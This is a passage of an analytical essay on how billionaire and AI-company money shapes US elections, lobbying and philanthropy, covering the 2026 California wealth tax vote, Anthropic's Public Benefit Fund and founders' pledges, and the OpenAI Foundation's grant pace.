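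That was the Associated Press count on November 9. By November 20, the agency had the vote against at 52%, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Neither count is certified, but the measure lost by both.

Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature cannot undo it, so a wealth tax in California would first require another statewide vote. One committee raised more than $333 million to defeat Proposition 40 and pass Proposition 42, including large donations from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Much of that money is probably already counted in the $378 million.

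Proposition 40 is the best case from 2026 for the view that money can buy a political outcome. Voters had no party label to follow, the spending was lopsided, and the result was close. If the campaign switched about 3 in 100 voters from yes to no, it decided the result. The donors spent $378 million, which by the union's estimate was less than 0.4% of the tax that billionaires avoided.

Results elsewhere fit the same explanation. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for high earners, after campaigns that cost far less. But income taxes are familiar, while California's Proposition 40 would have taxed assets, and California voters extended a higher income tax on the rich the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed Proposition 40. Any of these differences might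 account for a few percentage points.

Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave and take their tax payments with them. Page and Brin had already moved out of the state, according to *The great power gap* (Rogelberg, 2026). Newsom's public comments were close to Icardi's example of a government that is afraid to tax the rich because they might leave. The threat required no spending on advertising, and would not appear in any record of campaign spending.

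Voters, however, rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. The results show how unpopular data centers had become where residents voted on them, and that a popular vote can stop very rich companies. They are weaker evidence that money failed, since that depends on how much each side spent. Opponents may also have forced votes mainly where they expected to win.

### Why wins and losses are poor evidence

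Donors do not choose races at random, so their win rates can overstate or understate how much their money affects results. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Backing a candidate who was already going to win by 20 points improves a donor's record without changing the result, though the candidate may still give the donor access. A donor who backs only candidates in trouble will lose often, even if the money helps.

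The same difficulty affects research on lobbying. Gilens and Page describe a study by the political scientist Mark Smith, who examined 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position over four decades. The Chamber got its way fairly often, but Smith did not treat that as proof of influence, since a lobby can choose issues it expects to win.

Political money can deter legislators from proposing a law at all, and this effect is the hardest to observe. According to Sledge, the AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that built up a very large fund and used it to punish some candidates and reward others. Such a fund can influence legislators even when it isn't spent. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who count only the money donors spend to police who count only the robberies in which somebody fires a gun. A state legislator who saw $8 million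 spent against Bores may decide to leave AI alone if she believes the money defeated him, even if it had little to do with his loss.

The deterrence argument can also become impossible to disprove if people treat every win as evidence that money works and every loss as evidence that it works in secret. To test for deterrence, a researcher could compare how often legislators propose AI bills before and after a super PAC targets a colleague, or ask former legislators which bills they dropped and why. Until someone does, deterrence is a reasonable suspicion, though two facts from 2026 count against a strong version of it. Lasher made AI safety part of his campaign while the industry was spending millions against Bores over the same issue, and Andrews won a Senate seat by attacking her opponent's industry support.

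Taken together, the evidence shows that money reliably gets donors a hearing. It seems to do little to change votes between parties in a general election, but it can probably swing a close vote where people have no party label to guide them. These effects are enough to support Rawls's objection, which concerns unequal opportunities to influence decisions. However, the November 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the claim that billionaires control the outcome of American elections.

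### Lobbying and the media

Lobbying works mostly on details that few voters follow. In what may be the best attempt to measure its effect, Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied 98 issues before Congress and added up each side's lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership and other resources. Gilens and Page report that Baumgartner's team found a modest tendency for policy to favor the side with more resources. Companies lobby against one another, which may be one reason the tendency is modest.

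Billionaires can also gain political influence by owning a newspaper or a social network. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. He said endorsements make readers think a newspaper is biased. More than 200,000 people canceled their subscriptions, but that did not get the endorsement published.

The decision probably changed few votes, since most people who read the Post's editorials already had a view of Donald Trump. Years of slanted coverage may change more. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies carried Fox News by 2000 with similar towns where they didn't, and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election, such as the one in 2000. Musk's control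 of the social network X might have a larger or smaller effect, but outsiders would struggle to measure it because the company controls the data.

### Billionaires in office

Rich people can also hold power directly. The charity Oxfam estimates that billionaires are 4,000 times likelier to hold political office than less wealthy people worldwide, Rogelberg reports. The multiple is so large partly because few people hold office. National parliaments have about 44,000 members among nearly six billion adults, or one adult in about 130,000. At 4,000 times that rate, roughly 3% of billionaires, or around 90 of the world's 3,000, would have a seat.

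That calculation is a plausibility check, not Oxfam's own method, but it shows how much the multiple depends on who counts as an officeholder. Including mayors and town councillors would make officeholding far more common among ordinary people and could greatly shrink the multiple, while including billionaires who held office in the past would increase it. Offices also differ in power. China's parliament has had dozens of billionaire members, but it rarely defies the Communist Party. Some politicians also became rich because they held office, and the figure doesn't measure how often the money came first.

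Oxfam's more useful figure for the United States is that 100 billionaire families supplied one-sixth of the money that candidates, parties and political committees spent in the 2024 elections.

Musk was the largest of those donors, and he then took a government post without an election or a Senate vote. A week after the election, Trump named him as a leader of the Department of Government Efficiency, an effort to cut the federal government that formally began in January 2025. Musk's team gained access to agencies' computer systems, pressed large numbers of employees to leave and helped dismantle USAID, the main American agency for foreign aid. The White House told a court that he was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions, which made it harder to establish who was responsible for them.

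Nobody can say how much Musk's donations helped him get the job, since Trump also valued his fame, companies and social network. Defenders can fairly reply that every president brings in unelected advisers, and that voters chose Trump knowing Musk would have a role. But an ordinary supporter with the same ideas about government waste had no chance of getting the same position.

Musk's position also turned out to be insecure. He left at the end of May 2025 and within days was attacking Trump's main tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts, and Congress passed the bill despite Musk's opposition, ending the tax credits that had helped Tesla sell electric cars. The richest man in the world could not stop a law that hurt his own company once the president had turned against him, which is good evidence against the idea that billionaires control the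 American state. But it would not reassure a federal employee or an aid recipient whom Musk's decisions had already affected.

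## How much of the promised giving reaches the public

By election day, political committees have spent most of what they raised, while charities wait much longer to receive what donors promise them. AI companies and their founders have promised several hundred times what Elon Musk spent on the midterms, but most of that wealth is still in shares of those companies.

A large gift usually passes through four stages:

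1. Stated intention: the donor announces a gift but can still change their mind.
2. Binding transfer: the donor hands money or shares to a body that must use them for charity, and cannot take them back.
3. Grant: that body awards money to a particular organization.
4. Spending: a working charity uses the money to buy food or bed nets, or to pay nurses.

A pledge can be much larger than the amount charities have received so far. In one of its smaller gifts, Anthropic pledged $50 million in November 2026 for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy program and the charity GLIDE. Soon after the announcement, 1% of the money had therefore reached working charities, which is a normal pace for a new gift.

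### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The company said the fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It gave job disruption as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". Olson (2026) points out in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has not said whether displaced workers would receive payments.

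Eight days later, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it had contributed 846.8 million shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the two documents and finds no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have moved from one part of Anthropic to another. While they stay there, they do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what to pay out, and it may donate, transfer or sell the shares.

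The fund is therefore still a stated intention, though a firmer one than a press release, because Anthropic has issued the shares and described them in a filing for which it is legally liable. No outside charity has a claim on the shares yet, and Anthropic has published no timetable for distributing them. The company says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

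Anthropic's board may also add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the $83 offering price. The first milestone is about $124.50, and the price must close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. For the fund to reach roughly 11% of the company, the shares would have to more than triple, to about $280, and the board would have to approve all three additions.

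Some of Anthropic's other spending is easy to misclassify. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, describes a $200 million program on AI and jobs as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic's announcement presents it as an earlier company commitment. In June the company pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the nonprofits use AI. At least 400 host organizations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude, Fortune (2026) reports. With 400 hosts, the cash grants total about $4 million, under 3% of the pledge, and much of the rest pays the workers. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, is policy spending and should not count as charity.

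### Employees' pledges and the founders' 80%

About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged some of their shares to charity. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their equity.

The table shows the value of these promises at two share prices, the $58.90 that private investors paid in the spring and the $87.64 closing price on November 23, the stock's third day of trading.

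| Promise | Shares | At $58.90 | At $87.64 | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $50 billion | $74 billion | Intention, with shares set aside |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $14 billion | $21 billion | Mostly awaiting transfer |
| Company match | about 560 million | $33 billion | $49 billion | Shares reserved |
| Founders' pledge | about 1,350 million | $80 billion | $118 billion | Intention, revocable |
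| Total | about 3 billion | about $180 billion | about $260 billion | |

The total is about 18% of the company, close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic says will go to the public good. These shares are worth over $80 billion more at the November price than at the spring price, but their value could just as easily fall. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day, and by the close of the third day the promised shares had lost about a fifth of their value.

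The figures for employees are the least certain. They come from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, based on the 550 million or more shares that Anthropic had reserved to match pledges made before September 30. Employees would have pledged about 180 million shares if the company matched every pledge three to one, or about 550 million if it matched every pledge one to one. TechCrunch's estimate of 240 million implies a mixture of the two, which is reasonable, but the true number could be well above or below that.

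The match nevertheless looks more solid than the founders' pledge. Anthropic recorded an expense of $541 million for it in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, and has set aside stock for future matches. The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the weakest legally. The news agency AP valued it at $112 billion, a widely repeated figure based on the offering price. The founders can still revoke the pledge and have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Sataua notes that they could use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children.

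Like Musk, these donors could not sell all their shares at the latest price. The fund alone holds nearly as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record-breaking offering, and the promises together cover about three times as many. Donors can give shares instead of cash, but then the charities must sell them.

### Lockups and donor-advised funds

Most of the donors cannot give much yet because of a lockup, an agreement that stops insiders from disposing of their shares for some months after a company goes public, so that a rush of sales does not sink the price. Most Anthropic holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, which runs to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, though they can release some of their shares at around 180 days. If the founders do not give much stock before next summer, that is not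 evidence of bad faith, but the lockup would no longer explain it if they had still given little by 2029.

When the lockups end, many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit. The organization that runs the account becomes the legal owner of the money, so the transfer is binding, but the money can stay in the account indefinitely while the donor decides which charities to recommend. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider that works with Anthropic, expects AI workers to give more quickly than earlier generations did. He may be right, but he has an interest in selling the accounts.

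Donors can give away their shares before a company goes public. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who funded most of the malaria nets for Congo, put their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot trace the shares further. Still, their transfer is binding, while Anthropic's founders have so far only promised to make one.

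### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has already passed the second stage. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's for-profit company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The original nonprofit received this stake in exchange for its claims on the business when OpenAI reorganized, not as a gift from a billionaire.

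In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end assets, to more than 200 organizations.

The ratio is accurate, but it is an unfair measure of generosity. The restructuring closed only in late October 2025. The foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand, and it made grants of about three times that amount during the year. It also could not have spent most of the $167 billion quickly, because its wealth is in a company with no public share price.

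The figures for 2026 are a better test. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Times article. The approved grants equal 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025, or about 0.9% at the same pace over a full year. The amount paid out is probably between 0.1% and 0.5% of those assets.

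When it restructured, OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it set no deadline. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is 4% of that promise, and at the same annual pace the foundation would need almost 17 years to fulfill it. This is not a forecast, since new foundations usually speed up their giving as they hire staff.

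### Which donors have a legal deadline

American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year, and they can count some administrative costs toward that minimum. A foundation that falls short and does not catch up by the end of the following year owes a 30% tax on the shortfall. If the rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year (5% of $167 billion), more than five times its 2026 pace.

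The payout rule for private foundations does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity. It also does not cover Anthropic's fund, which is a company subsidiary, or donor-advised funds. The largest pools of AI money therefore have no legal deadline for giving. If Anthropic's founders gave their shares to private foundations of their own, the rule would apply to those foundations.

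Donors have a reasonable case for waiting. If $1 billion grows by 10% in a year and the price of a bed net stays the same, a donor who waits can buy 10% more nets. Children who would have slept under a net this year will die, but waiting could save more children later. The argument works only if the donor eventually gives and good opportunities remain. It also favors holding a spread of investments, whereas the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund each depend on one company in a volatile industry. The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Olson calculated that 5% of the company would be worth $100 billion if the market valued it at $2 trillion. Five weeks later the shares were worth $74 billion.

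The Gates Foundation shows that a very large foundation can give much faster. It has been spending about $9 billion a year from an endowment of less than $80 billion, more than twice the legal minimum, and it plans to close by the end of 2045. It had about 25 years to build the staff and partnerships needed to spend at this pace. The OpenAI Foundation could not have matched that pace in 2026, but it could adopt a similar closing date now.

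### What earlier donors did with their promises

The best precedent for the pledge by Anthropic's founders is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Neither pledge is legally binding.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reviewed the pledge in 2025, when it had about 250 signatories. It judged that only one living couple among the original American signatories, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. It counted eight who had met the target among the 22 American signatories who had died. Thirty-two of the original 57 American signatories were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. The institute estimated that the original group had given about $206 billion,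 of which around 80% went to private foundations.

The Giving Pledge organization called the review misleading and said it relied on incomplete data. Some giving is indeed missing from public records, especially gifts through donor-advised funds. Living signatories also haven't broken the pledge, since it allows them to give through their wills.

A generous donor whose investments do well can also fail the institute's test. Suppose someone worth $10 billion in 2010 gave away $6 billion over the next 15 years, while the rest of his fortune grew to $12 billion. He has given away more than half of what he had when he signed, but only a third of the $18 billion he has had in total. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more to anyone worried about concentrated wealth, because he is richer than he was in 2010.

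These objections weaken the conclusion about living donors, but they do little to explain the results for donors who have died, because those donors have no more time to give. By the institute's count, 14 of the 22 who died missed a target well below the 80% that Anthropic's founders have set themselves. Some of those 14 may have given in ways the institute could not see. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, but he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

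MacKenzie Scott is a partial exception. Since her divorce from Jeff Bezos in 2019, she has given away more than $26 billion, mostly directly to working charities and with few conditions. She remains very rich because her Amazon shares have risen, but her record is strong evidence that a donor with a new fortune can give much of it away without first spending a decade building an institution.

The Musk Foundation shows that a binding transfer to a foundation doesn't guarantee that much of the money will reach the public. The foundation holds about $16 billion and gave away about $400 million in 2025, or about 2.5% of its assets, Fortune reported in November 2026. Most of that went to another of Elon Musk's nonprofits. Less than $200 million went outside his organizations, and he put more than twice as much into the 2026 midterms.

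A grant from one Musk nonprofit to another doesn't benefit the public until the recipient spends the money, but it may still do good if the recipient spends it well. In earlier years, the main recipient was a nonprofit that planned to open schools in Texas. A payout of 2.5% in one year does not by itself break the 5% rule, because foundations have an extra year to catch up. The Musk Foundation has needed that extra time before. The New York Times found from its tax filings that it ended 2023 about $421 million short of its required giving.

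### What a gift of shares costs the donor

Bezos gave away $198.9 million of Amazon stock over two days in November, including shares he had held since 1994, according to another Fortune report. Shares like these, bought for almost nothing, are the most tax-efficient gift a rich American can make.

Take an Anthropic employee with $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would owe up to 23.8% in federal tax on the gain and keep $762,000. If she gives them to a charity or a donor-advised fund instead, nobody pays tax on the gain, and she can deduct the full $1 million from her taxable income. Since 2026 such a deduction has saved people in the top bracket at most 35 cents on the dollar, so her income tax falls by about $350,000. The gift leaves her $412,000 worse off than selling would have done, and the federal government forgoes the other $588,000. (State taxes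 would change these figures, as would a small part of the gift that she cannot deduct.)

If Anthropic matches her gift three to one, charities receive $4 million for her $412,000. The $3 million match comes from Anthropic's shareholders, who own a smaller share of the company after it issues new stock. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* drew investors' attention to this cost before the company went public. Shareholders will also pay for whatever the Public Benefit Fund gives away. Because the founders own about 10% of the company, other shareholders will bear about 90% of that cost. Those shareholders bought or kept their shares knowing about the fund, but the founders cannot claim all of the credit for it.

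A founder, by contrast, would leave most of the deduction unused. A donor can deduct gifts of shares each year only up to 30% of income, or 20% if the shares go to a private foundation, and can carry any excess forward for five years. Each of Anthropic's founders has promised about $16 billion at the offering price. To deduct all of it, a founder would need more than $53 billion of income over six years, more than twice the value of their entire stake. The main tax saving would be the 23.8% tax on the gain, which the founder could also avoid by keeping the shares until death, because heirs owe no income tax on gains from before the death.

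Critics' estimate that the public pays 35% or more of such gifts is therefore roughly right, or even too low, for a well-paid employee, but it is probably wrong for a founder who gives away 80% of a fortune, since he bears most of the cost himself.

### Whether charities can spend it

Even money that reaches a charity does not help anyone until the charity can use it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025, so the sector as a whole could probably absorb it. But much of it may go to a small group of organizations that AI donors favor. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in that group, has directed about $8 billion since 2014.

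Even GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households, faces practical limits on how fast it can grow. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, and the charity supplies phones for about $15 each to those who have none. It has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and raised investment this year to build a larger supply chain for phones. Charities with more complicated programs have to find trained staff, government partners and places to work. The nets funded by the malaria grant for Congo will not hang over beds until 2027.

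Charities also take a risk if they expand before the money arrives. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, had promised grants to many organizations when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of the grants, though some recipients had already made plans around the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told AP that groups connected to effective altruism have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That will be difficult if many of their new donors hold stock in the same company.

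## Whether giving reduces the donor's power or extends it

A charity that relies on one funder has reason to stay on good terms with them. A billionaire who gives away half his fortune may therefore keep much of his influence, or gain some where he had none.

In 1910 John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation that would hold part of his oil fortune. Opponents suspected him of trying to extend his power, so his advisers offered to cap the foundation's assets, limit its life and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees. Congress still did not grant the charter. New York State chartered the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913 without those limits.

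### Unaccountable money, paternalism and democratic control

In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich recounts Rockefeller's attempt and argues that foundations fit badly in a democracy. Voters cannot remove a foundation's trustees, and the trustees have no customers to lose. Grant recipients seldom complain about a funder they may need again. The founder can also bind the foundation to his chosen purposes long after his death.

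The tax subsidy per dollar given is also larger for rich donors than for poor ones. A donor in the top bracket saves 35 cents on each dollar, while a worker in the 12% bracket saves 12 cents. If the worker doesn't itemize her deductions, she gets that saving only on the first $1,000 she gives in cash.

Reich nevertheless defends foundations, because trustees who don't have to please customers or voters can pay for an experiment that may take 20 years and will probably fail. Officials who need results before the next election can seldom fund one. If the experiment works, the public can decide whether to adopt it. This defense covers only foundations that take such risks and let others decide whether to adopt the results. Andrew Carnegie came close to meeting the second condition when he paid for nearly 1,700 American library buildings. A town had to provide the site and promise an annual budget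 of about a tenth of his gift, so its officials could turn him down, and some towns did refuse.

Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can be generous and effective but still paternalistic, if the donor overrides the recipients' judgment about matters that are properly theirs to decide. The social reformer Jane Addams saw this in George Pullman, who she thought had tried to be good to the workers at his railcar factory without ever consulting them. Pullman built them a handsome town near Chicago but would not let them own their homes. They went on strike in 1894, after he cut their wages without cutting their rents.

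The best reply is that donors sometimes have good reasons not to leave the choice to each recipient. An insecticide-treated net also protects the neighbors by killing mosquitoes that would have bitten them. A family spending its own cash has little reason to count that benefit, so it may buy too few nets.

Donors can also ask people what they value. GiveWell helped pay for a survey of about 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana, who on average valued saving a child under five more than saving someone older. Individual donors may disagree. In 2010 Dario Amodei wrote on GiveWell's blog that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson reports that a former White House official ridiculed the remark this October. Many philosophers would find Amodei's view defensible, but a donor who applied it would spend less on malaria nets, which mostly save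 young children, than the people in the survey might want.

Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that citizens of a democracy should decide together on matters that shape their common life. His objection to donors making these decisions would remain even if every recipient agreed with every donor. If a donor decides what schools teach, citizens have lost control of the schools, even if they like the lessons.

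Some donors answer that promoting ideas is their right. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Policy Philanthropy and Its Key Role in Civil Society* distinguishes charitable gifts to organizations that work on policy from gifts to candidates and parties, and defends the charitable gifts as protected by the First Amendment. This establishes a legal right to give, but Lechterman could accept that right and still object to the unequal influence that results.

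Lechterman has a harder time answering the objection that citizens who decide together often neglect people without a vote, such as Congolese children. Public control of gifts would also mean control by whoever is in office. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the Council on Foundations, which represents about 1,000 nonprofits, had started a publicity campaign because its members felt more scrutiny from the federal government and populist movements. Donors to causes that an administration dislikes have reason to want some distance from it. Lechterman's case is therefore much stronger for gifts that reshape an institution citizens already run, such as a public school system, than for gifts to people whom governments neglect.

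### Charity that works like lobbying

If companies use charity to buy influence, their gifts should follow political power. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) tested this with grants from foundations linked to the largest American companies. The researchers recorded each recipient's congressional district, then looked at how giving there changed when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company.

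If a representative joins the committee that oversees banks, the pattern Bertrand and colleagues found implies that bank foundations will start giving more to charities in her district, even though those charities are no needier than before. The companies' political action committees (PACs), which donate to candidates, changed their giving in the same way. When a representative left Congress, grants to the district fell for a while. The economists also found that nonprofits with a member of Congress on their board were four times as likely as similar nonprofits to receive grants.

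"Tax-Exempt Lobbying" estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times what companies give through PACs and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. An earlier version of the paper put the lobbying figure at about 40%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the model. The estimate also implies that about 94% of corporate giving has no such motive.

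The study cannot show that any representative did a company a favor in return. A newly powerful representative might introduce local charities to executives she meets through her committee, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the companies had no plan to influence her. The data cover corporate foundations, so they do not show how founders give their own money.

The same economists, joined by Brad Hackinen, came closer to policy in *Hall of Mirrors* (2018). Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it must usually publish a draft and invite comments, and officials may take a comment from a charity as an independent view. The economists matched comments on rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax returns of corporate foundations. They found three patterns:

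- Soon after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, that nonprofit was more likely to comment on rules the company had also commented on.
- Its comments were closer in content to the company's than those of other nonprofits were.
- When the company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

These patterns could arise even if nobody changed their mind for money. A company may look for nonprofits that already agree with it and give them the means to speak up. Agencies may also repeat a company's language without giving it the rule it wants. But in either case, an official may mistake the views of a company and a group it pays for two independent opinions.

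In the 2010s, for example, nonprofits that had taken money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo spoke out against proposed soda taxes and other restrictions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and some of those proposals failed. Disclosure would help officials discount such comments. The tax returns are already public, but connecting a grant to a comment takes a lot of work. Bertrand and her co-authors also warn, as Chicago Booth reports, that tighter limits on lobbying and PACs might push more money into channels like these.

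### The Gates Foundation and American schools

In 2009 the Gates Foundation began a program to improve teaching in three school districts and four groups of charter schools. The districts and charter groups rated teachers by observing lessons and measuring gains in students' test scores, then used the ratings in decisions about training, pay and dismissal. The program cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million. School systems, the federal government and other funders paid the rest, so for each dollar it gave, the foundation helped direct about $1.70 of other people's money.

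Brian Stecher and his colleagues at the research organization RAND, working with the American Institutes for Research, published their evaluation in 2018. The schools had adopted most of the program, but their students' test scores and graduation rates were about the same as those at similar schools outside it. This may be partly because many of those other schools had started to rate teachers in similar ways.

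Teacher ratings spread because state and federal officials adopted them too. The Obama administration's Race to the Top competition rewarded states for such policies, and the Gates Foundation paid for consultants to help some states apply. By 2017, 44 states had changed how they evaluated teachers. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues later studied those changes nationally and found no effect on average student achievement. Nobody knows how many states would have acted without Gates, since the administration already favored the idea.

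An earlier Gates program had better results in at least one city. From 2000 the foundation spent heavily on small high schools, and in 2009 Bill Gates wrote that many of them had not raised achievement significantly. In New York City, however, winning a place at one raised a student's chance of graduating by about nine percentage points. The research organization MDRC measured this by comparing students who got into oversubscribed schools with those who didn't, since admission to those schools was random.

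The foundation deserves credit for paying outsiders to measure its failures, which many governments avoid doing. Its small schools fit Reich's defense fairly well. The teacher ratings do not, because most states adopted them years before the RAND evaluation was finished. Elected officials could still back out, as Hillsborough County in Florida began to do in 2015, but by then its teachers and students had been in the program for several years.

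### Who controls the AI giving bodies

Anthropic's board controls the company's Public Benefit Fund for now. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' voting majority decides the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Displaced workers, whom Anthropic mentions as possible beneficiaries, have no say at any stage.

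A private foundation must publish its grants, avoid deals that benefit insiders and stay almost entirely out of lobbying. Congress set most of these rules in 1969. Capital Research Center's *The Tenuous Place of Big Philanthropy in America's Social Contract* cites the law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean, who call the 1969 law a "Grand Bargain" that reassured the public about elite giving. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company, so these rules do not apply to it. It also gets no charitable deduction for shares it is still holding, so Reich's complaint about subsidies does not yet apply to it.

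Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations in any country. This limit is useful, but Anthropic set it and could presumably change it. It also would not stop the fund from supporting a nonprofit that later comments on AI rules, which is the kind of influence *Hall of Mirrors* describes. Anthropic could address most of that problem by publishing every grant and asking recipients to disclose the money whenever they comment on AI policy.

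Probably nobody votes the fund's shares now, because Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary it controls. If the fund gave ordinary Class A shares to a charity, the charity could vote them, but the founders would keep their majority even if the fund gave away everything it has.

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger legal position, because it appoints the company's board instead of answering to it. Its weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, all 11 of the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September, about six weeks before a deadline OpenAI had agreed on with California's attorney general.

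Nine directors sit on both boards, so a dispute between the charity and the company would mostly be among people who owe duties to both. The foundation has an outside supervisor because attorneys general can sue to protect charitable assets. Anthropic's fund has no equivalent while its shares remain company property.

The OpenAI Foundation gives its recipients a good deal of freedom. On October 1 it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted and recipients may use any company's AI products, or none, whereas Anthropic's Claude Corps gives its host charities free credits for Anthropic's own model. But the foundation still chose the recipients and the theme, which was how AI could help their communities, so a group that wanted to campaign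 for less AI in public services was unlikely to win a grant.

### AI research and journalism that depend on donors

Some of those grants went to local newsrooms and organizations that support them. One recipient, the Colorado News Collaborative, connects 200 news outlets. The money could affect coverage even if nobody asks a reporter to go easy on OpenAI, because an editor who hopes for another grant may be more cautious. Unrestricted grants reduce this risk but do not remove it.

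Researchers have long been in a similar position. In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those who disclosed their funding had received some from large technology companies. The study is old and small, and it does not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies have reason to fund the best researchers whatever those researchers believe.

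Researchers can depend on AI companies for data as well as money. For *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 funders, researchers, technologists and advocates. Many of them noted that AI companies dominate the data on what AI is doing to jobs and that credible independent data are not available. A professor on a public salary may therefore still need a lab's permission to study how people use its model. The interviewees wanted independent measurement, which would need funding. The Packard Foundation, which grew out of an earlier technology fortune, commissioned the study, and two of the three authors disclose that they work there.

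The nonprofit METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has declined payment from labs for its evaluations, although labs have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because a lab can withdraw access from a tester it dislikes. A law guaranteeing access would be a better safeguard. Newsrooms can keep donors away from editorial decisions, and research groups can publish their funding and look for several unrelated funders. These measures help most when a group could survive losing its largest donor.

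Gifts of stock can also discourage criticism, because a research group that holds Anthropic shares loses money if it publishes something that lowers their price. The group can avoid this by selling the shares as soon as it receives them, unless the donor has asked it to wait.

### The dispute over effective altruism

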